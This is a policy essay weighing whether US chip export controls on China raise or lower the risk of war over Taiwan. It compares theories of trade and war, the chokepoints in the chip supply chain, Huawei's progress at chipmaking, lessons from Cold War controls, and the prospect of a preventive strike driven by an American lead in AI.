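The technology analyst Ben Thompson also worries that controls could lead to war, but his argument draws on the silicon shield, the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack, rather than on Copeland's theory. In Stratechery's *Chips and China*, published three weeks after the October 2022 controls, he asked what use TSMC would be to China once China could no longer buy its best chips. This is the liberal opportunity-cost argument applied to one company, since China has a reason to spare TSMC for as long as it is a customer.

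Thompson also raised a less familiar worry about basic chips. China was building many factories for the older kinds of chip used in cars and household appliances, while the United States had few. In 2019 the American share of the market was 6% for chips of 28 to 45 nanometres (smaller sizes are generally more advanced) and 9% for still older types. If TSMC disappeared, the United States might find simple chips harder to replace than advanced ones, because Intel was only three to five years behind TSMC at the advanced end. As China made more of the simple chips itself, it would lose less than the United States from TSMC's disappearance. Thompson still doubted that there would be a war, because the two economies were so closely connected in other ways.

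By February 2025 he had set out a full proposal in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. The United States should let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. It should also close the loopholes in its ban on chipmaking equipment, so that Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC, the country's leading one, fall further behind. Chinese firms would then buy from TSMC because its chips were better, and would feel less urgency about building an alternative. The United States would also subsidise factories at home, for basic chips and for advanced ones made by Intel, to reduce its own dependence on Taiwan.

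Thompson is candid about the drawbacks. He concedes that the plan would "unleash" Chinese AI and might push China to invent its own equipment, and he calls some of its elements, taken alone, distasteful or even dangerous. He repeated it in January 2026 in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, in reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called the H200 sales a big mistake. (Thompson also argues that a decisive American lead in AI would itself endanger TSMC, a point for the next section.)

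Thompson's plan resembles Copeland's 2022 advice, since both would supply chips and withhold machines. But by Copeland's theory, the plan is safe only if Beijing believes the chips will keep coming, because China would lose more from a cutoff if it also lacked the machines. After the reversals of 2025 and 2026, Beijing would have little reason to trust an American promise to keep supplying them. Chinese leaders would probably take the chips and go on funding SMIC in case the supply stopped. If Congress passes the three bills, it will tighten the equipment ban as Thompson proposes, but move further from supplying the chips that were supposed to make China want peace.

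### Chokepoints and the silicon shield

Pham and Scholten think the silicon shield idea is wrong about what protects Taiwan. They argue that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its factories would give China a reason to invade. China could capture and run them and reach the technological frontier at once, much as Japan hoped to use the oilfields of Southeast Asia.

TSMC depends on chokepoints, supply-chain steps controlled by one or a few suppliers that are hard to replace. It needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. ASML needs light sources and optics from the German firms TRUMPF and Zeiss. Chip design software is mostly American, and many of the specialty chemicals are Japanese. ASML and TSMC have reportedly developed a way to disable the machines remotely after a takeover. An invader would therefore capture factories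 that produced nothing. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

They tested the wider theory in a journal article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). To study when international crises escalate, they used qualitative comparative analysis, which codes each case for the presence or absence of several conditions and looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. They conclude that trade through complex supply chains generally promotes peace, and that bringing production home can unintentionally endanger it. They illustrate the mechanism with a case study of chips and Taiwan.

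The study is useful support, but its method identifies patterns and does not measure how much difference a supply chain makes. Because it starts with crises, it misses any that trade prevented, as Copeland's survey did. Few past crises can have involved a supply chain as concentrated as the one for advanced chips, so applying the general result to Taiwan depends mostly on the reasoning about chokepoints.

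Pham and Scholten use this theory to argue that the United States is weakening its own deterrent. Export controls, tariffs and subsidies for domestic factories each make sense alone, but together they push China to replace every foreign supplier in its chip supply chain. Once it has done so, it will lose less by going to war. If the United States also becomes self-sufficient, it will have less reason to defend Taiwan. Pham and Scholten want controls limited to technology with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They accept new TSMC factories in Arizona, which still depend on suppliers in allied countries, but oppose reproducing the whole supply chain inside the United States.

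The argument combines two deterrents that export controls affect differently. The first is the trade China would lose in a war, which controls reduce because China can't lose access to chips it already can't buy. The second is that captured factories would be useless to China. Controls don't weaken this deterrent until China can build and maintain its own equivalents of ASML's machines, which Pham and Scholten say credible assessments place no earlier than 2030. Until then, withholding ASML's machines from China may even strengthen it. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that the testudo works for as long as China needs those machines.

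The argument also depends heavily on how far controls are responsible for China's drive for self-sufficiency. Copeland thinks they only accelerated it, and if he is right, removing them would not stop it. Pham and Scholten concede that someone who expects war soon and less danger later might reasonably prefer the technological lead that controls provide now. They reach their own conclusion by assuming that the danger is spread over many years. They also think chokepoints are better at deterring a full invasion than at deterring a blockade or other pressure short of war.

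They cite Copeland's theory only to show that ordinary trade is a weak deterrent, because a state that fears losing a resource may conquer it. They argue that nobody can conquer a supply chain spread across a dozen countries. This is a strong objection to comparing chips with oil. Even if Chinese leaders became as pessimistic as Japan's were in 1941, taking Taiwan would not give them what they lacked. China would still have a motive to attack, since it claims the island for reasons unrelated to chips.

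### A model of decoupling

Whether reducing trade with a rival makes a country safer is the subject of Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*. They extend the bargaining model described in the first section. Each government announces how costly war would be for it, and the one that announces the higher cost makes a concession to the other. Both are therefore tempted to announce too little, and talks collapse if both go too far. The chance that a dispute ends peacefully is

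s = (C₁ + C₂)² / η²

where C₁ and C₂ are the two countries' opportunity costs of war, measured in lost consumption, and η is the amount of private information. If the two costs together exceed η, peace is certain. The concession that country 1 should expect to make is (C₁ − C₂)/2. Suppose war would cost the United States 14.4% of its consumption and China 14.2%. The United States would then have to concede something worth 0.1% of consumption to keep the peace.

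A country that trades less with its rival lowers its own cost of war, so it concedes less in peacetime. The paradox in the title is that trading less also reduces the sum in the formula, which makes war more likely.

Mayer and colleagues combined the formula with a model of world trade calibrated on data from 1995 to 2020. They assumed a conventional war would cut each country's output by 13% and disrupt their trade. Such a war's cost to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4% of consumption, including about 1.3 points from lost trade. China's growing exports also changed the balance of bargaining power. In the mid-1990s China made concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption, but by 2015 it made none.

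They then simulated a rise in US tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. If the tariffs raised the cost of trade by 25%, China's exports to the United States would fall to about a third of their former level, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully would fall by about 3 percentage points. Because the formula squares the combined cost, a drop of only 1.5% in that cost is enough to lower the chance of peace by this much. The best increase in trade costs for the United States is 8% when the model includes the risk of war and 13% when it doesn't.

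These estimates depend on η, which nobody can observe. The 3-point figure assumes that any dispute in 2018 would certainly have ended peacefully. If the chance of peace was already 70% or lower, modest decoupling brings a security benefit, because limiting the damage of a likely war matters more than preventing it. The chance would have to be below 60% to justify a 13% increase. The model therefore gives a reason to oppose decoupling only to people who believe that war is currently unlikely.

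It also simulates tariffs rather than chip controls. By the same logic, a ban on selling chips would probably reduce what both countries stand to lose from war and so make peace less secure. But the model assumes that all other countries stay neutral and that the belligerents' cost of trading with them rises by less than 3%. A war over Taiwan would be very different because the chip factories both sides rely on would be in the war zone. The leaders in the model also weigh only the trade they have now, not the trade they fear losing, so expectations play no part.

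Thompson, Pham and Scholten, and Mayer and colleagues all rely on opportunity costs, and only Copeland on trade expectations. The two approaches imply different periods of greatest danger. If opportunity costs keep the peace, a China that makes its own advanced chips is more dangerous than a dependent one, and the risk grows as SMIC catches up. On Copeland's theory, a self-sufficient China would no longer have to fear an embargo, so that motive for war would disappear. The worst period would come earlier, while China still needed foreign chips and had given up hope of getting them.

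## The argument for restricting chips, and where the two sides disagree

Supporters of chip controls are mainly concerned with power. Advanced chips let a country build better AI, which supporters expect to bring military strength. They therefore argue that selling chips to China strengthens a rival, and they doubt that the sales would do much to restrain it.

### The case for controls

Dario Amodei made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released AI models that came close to American ones at lower cost. He expected AI that outperforms almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, which he expected American companies to have. If China had them too, he doubted that the two sides would stay balanced, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and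 has a large industrial base. If China did not, he expected the United States and its allies to lead, and since AI can help develop better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei added a point about timing. He argued that China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that someone will probably build AI this powerful before China catches up. He therefore saw no reason to help China in the meantime. At Davos that month he called the H200 sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

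Amodei's latest proposal is a coalition of democracies that share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He hopes other countries, ideally all of them, will join the coalition over time. In Copeland's terms, this offers China future trade on political conditions. But one condition is giving up AI-powered repression, so Beijing would probably see the offer as a refusal to trade.

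Supporters concentrate on chips for a reason that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, gave a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He said China is investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lags only in computing power. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times what the United States added. He also argued that China channels commercial AI into its military, and that AI is already useful for attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group it linked to the Chinese state using its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the tactical work.

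Chhabra rejects the idea that sales would keep China dependent. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says China tends to buy a technology until its own firms can make it, then push out the foreign supplier and compete for the rest of the world market. He sees almost no chance of stopping this in chips. But he also says that US action against the Chinese firms ZTE and Huawei in President Trump's first term made it risky for China to rely on American technology. By his account, then, American restrictions were already strengthening China's drive for self-sufficiency before the controls of 2022, as Copeland's theory would predict.

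Both sides of this debate have money at stake. Controls deprive Anthropic's Chinese competitors of chips. Chhabra answers that the company has given up revenue by refusing to serve firms with majority Chinese ownership. Nvidia loses sales, and it reported a $5.5 billion hit from the spring 2025 restrictions, according to the think tank ITIF (2025). Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that allowing only chips slightly better than China's best gives American chipmakers a reason to exaggerate how good China's are. The two sides' interests also overlap, since Nvidia and Microsoft planned in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted. Amodei was therefore criticising one of his own backers.

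This is the realist worry about relative gains, applied to a technology that might decide who is stronger for decades. Someone with this worry can accept that controls make war somewhat more likely and still support them. If falling behind China in AI would be as bad as a war over Taiwan, controls are worthwhile when they reduce the chance of falling behind by more than they increase the chance of war. If falling behind would be much worse than a war, a much smaller reduction is enough. Both chances are guesses, and people who agree about the theory can still disagree widely about them.

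### Whether China could use captured factories

Pham and Scholten object to comparing chips with oil, arguing that an invader could not run TSMC's factories without foreign suppliers. Thompson expects an invasion to destroy the factories anyway.

Thompson gives another reason for doubt. When the White House raised the idea of TSMC taking over Intel's factories, he objected in Stratechery that one chipmaker can't simply run another's plant, because each company tunes its chemicals, equipment and production lines to its own process. If TSMC would have to rebuild Intel's lines before using them, SMIC would have at least as much trouble with TSMC's. SMIC would also depend on TSMC's engineers, who might refuse to work for an occupier or might already have left.

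To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how long the machines could run without servicing from ASML and how many engineers would stay. The evidence so far suggests Taiwan's advanced factories are much less worth seizing than an oilfield. But on Copeland's theory, what matters is what Chinese leaders believe, and the Chinese economist who proposed seizing TSMC in 2022 evidently thought the factories were worth having. The United States and its allies therefore have an interest in making the obstacles widely known.

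### Whether controls speed up or slow down Chinese chipmaking

Critics of controls can point to Huawei's success at home. By July 2026 Chinese suppliers had more than half of China's AI chip market, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). In the autumn Huawei's Eric Xu said the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). ITIF argues that controls accelerated China's efforts to close the gap, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a whole-of-nation effort to replace Western chip technology.

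Market share is a poor measure of Huawei's progress, because it would rise as Nvidia left the market even if Huawei's chips did not improve. Total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, is a better measure. McGuire estimated it in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025, using the two companies' published plans. He deliberately assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than most analysts expected: 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output came to about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster.

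Later evidence mostly supports him. In 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He noted that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trailed an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei plans to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). By McGuire's reading of the plans, the 960 will be Huawei's first chip to beat the H200.

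Huawei's history suggests that controls are a large part of the reason. In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. McGuire says that after losing access to TSMC, Huawei released no new AI chip until 2024, and that one was substantially worse relative to its rivals. Shortages also suggest that controls have held Huawei back. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million of the silicon pieces that go into its chips but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked advanced memory. The United States had restricted that memory in December 2024.

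The two sides are partly describing different controls. A ban on selling chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to win from Nvidia, and those customers bring money and programmers who learn to use its products. A ban on selling chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. The chip ban probably speeds up China's industry and the machine ban slows it down, and so far the slowing effect looks stronger. This supports the half of Thompson's plan that would tighten the machine ban.

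Even if trade discourages war, it doesn't follow that Washington should sell China the chips. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. That is a strong argument against the sales for anyone who thinks the next few years are decisive. Thompson, however, wants China to rely on imports that heavily, because it would then have a great deal to lose.

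#### Lessons from the Cold War

The closest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Lind and Mastanduno draw three warnings from it in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The list of restricted goods kept growing, which made it harder to enforce. The Soviet Union obtained important technology anyway, through smuggling, spying and third countries. And enforcement caused bitter quarrels among allies. In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery, and American analysts later found much quieter propellers on Soviet submarines.

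They find today's conditions less favourable. The Soviet economy made poor use of the technology it acquired, whereas Chinese firms absorb and build on what they acquire. America's allies also trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet Union. Recent events fit the warnings, as the 2022 controls have grown to cover rented computers abroad and shipments to several friendly countries, and the MATCH Act would set a deadline for the Dutch and Japanese governments. According to a Brookings analysis, extending chip controls to third countries would mostly isolate American companies.

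But CoCom probably did delay the Soviets. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Soon afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Lind and Mastanduno foresee a contest lasting decades, so for them such a delay is a modest gain that may not justify the damage to alliances. Amodei and Chhabra expect AI to transform military power within a few years, so for them it could be enough. The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon powerful AI will arrive than about how well controls work.

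Nobody can observe how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without controls, but some predictions are easy to check. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. If the gap is much smaller by then, or SMIC moves well beyond the chip generation where it has been stuck, the case that controls are working will be much weaker.

### Whether AI gives China a reason to strike first

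Thompson also argues that chip controls become dangerous if they succeed. He thinks China has held back from Taiwan partly because its advantages in manufacturing and military strength grow every year. An American lead in militarily useful AI would reverse that trend, and China would then do better to act soon. It could destroy TSMC's factories with missiles, without invading. He wrote in Stratechery in January 2026 that this would be China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI that made it militarily unassailable.

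This would be a preventive war, as Copeland thinks Japan's was, but Japan expected to decline because it was losing its oil, while China would expect to decline because of American AI. Copeland's remedy, a credible promise of continued trade, might therefore fail. Chip sales would remove China's motive only if it received enough chips to close the gap in AI, and supporters of controls want to keep that gap open. China would also be attacking only to deprive the United States of the factories, so it wouldn't matter whether they worked after being captured.

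Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a broader version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state that sees a rival approaching dominance in AI to sabotage the rival's projects, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centers. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter both sides from seeking dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack. By this reasoning, TSMC is an especially tempting target because so many American AI projects depend on it and it is so close to China.

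Amodei's writing gives China some grounds for fear. He doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter a country with very powerful AI, which might find ways to track submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He offers this as a reason for democracies to develop such AI first. A Chinese official who found this threat plausible would have to worry about China's own deterrent.

Still, destroying TSMC would be a poor way for China to catch up. American companies would keep the millions of chips they already have. On McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei would need fifty years at its 2027 rate of production to match what Nvidia makes in 2027 alone. A strike would slow the United States without putting China ahead, and it would risk war with a nuclear power that still had the better AI. It would make more sense before the United States had built up its stock of chips than after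 the American lead had become obvious. The danger of a strike would also be greater if the first country to reach some level of AI gained a decisive advantage and needed more new chips to get there.

Chinese leaders take the gap seriously. Chhabra quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies and seize the initiative. That sounds like a plan to catch up, as one would expect from a government that thought it had time. Thompson's argument would become much more worrying if senior Chinese officials began to describe an American lead in AI as permanent or as a threat to China's nuclear forces.

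### Rare earths and mutual dependence

The United States also depends on China, above all for rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. On the liberal view, this mutual dependence should make both governments more careful. But the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state that controls a chokepoint in technology, finance or information can use it to coerce everyone who relies on it. They call this weaponized interdependence. Their main example is the United States, but the idea fits China's position in rare earths equally well.

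Both governments used their chokepoints in 2025. After a truce that spring, the dispute resumed in the autumn when Washington introduced its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies and Beijing announced broad licence requirements for rare earths. McGuire had argued that the United States would come out ahead if the trade war escalated, but by November each government had suspended its measure, which suggests that neither wanted to escalate further.

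That outcome supports the liberal view in the short run, but it is less reassuring over a longer period because it gave each government more reason to end its own dependence. Lind and Mastanduno stress that chokepoints weaken with time, as the target finds substitutes and other countries tire of enforcing the restrictions. Chhabra thinks any exchange of American technology for Chinese minerals would last only until China could make the technology itself. Chinese officials could equally suspect that Washington will bargain only until it has other sources of rare earths.

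In Copeland's terms, both states then depend on trade and have poor expectations of its future, so either can start the trade-security spiral. If the United States replaces Chinese rare earths before China replaces ASML's machines, Beijing will lose its best means of retaliating while it still needs foreign technology. This could realistically happen, because new mines and refineries are probably easier to build than those machines. How long the balance of 2025 lasts will depend on how quickly each country finds substitutes.

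### How much chips matter to Beijing's decisions about Taiwan

All these arguments matter less if Chinese leaders would make the same decision about Taiwan whatever happened to chips. China's claim to the island is decades older than TSMC. The Communist Party treats it as a question of sovereignty, and a leader who appeared to give it up could lose power. Thompson himself lists military strength, broader economic ties and the island's ambiguous legal status, along with TSMC, among the things that have kept the peace.

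China's behaviour suggests that it keeps Taiwan and the chip controls largely separate, responding to political events with military pressure and to trade restrictions with its own. It held large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and again in May 2024, after the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing regards as a separatist. When the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024, China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

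In 2025 Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington was willing to sell. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, and the later approval of the H200 fits that reading. A government that can refuse chips to improve its bargaining position is not yet desperate for them. Japan did not try this tactic with American oil in 1941.

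Chips could still have a small influence on a decision to go to war. A government that already wanted to take Taiwan might wait longer if war would cut off chips it needed, or act sooner if it expected an American lead in AI to make taking the island permanently impossible. Military exercises are also an imperfect guide to how leaders would decide on a war. Beijing's response to the three bills before Congress, if they become law, would come closer to a test. Restrictions on minerals would fit the pattern so far. If Beijing instead sent ships around Taiwan and cited the chip laws as the reason, people who compare the controls to the oil embargo would have much better evidence than they have now.
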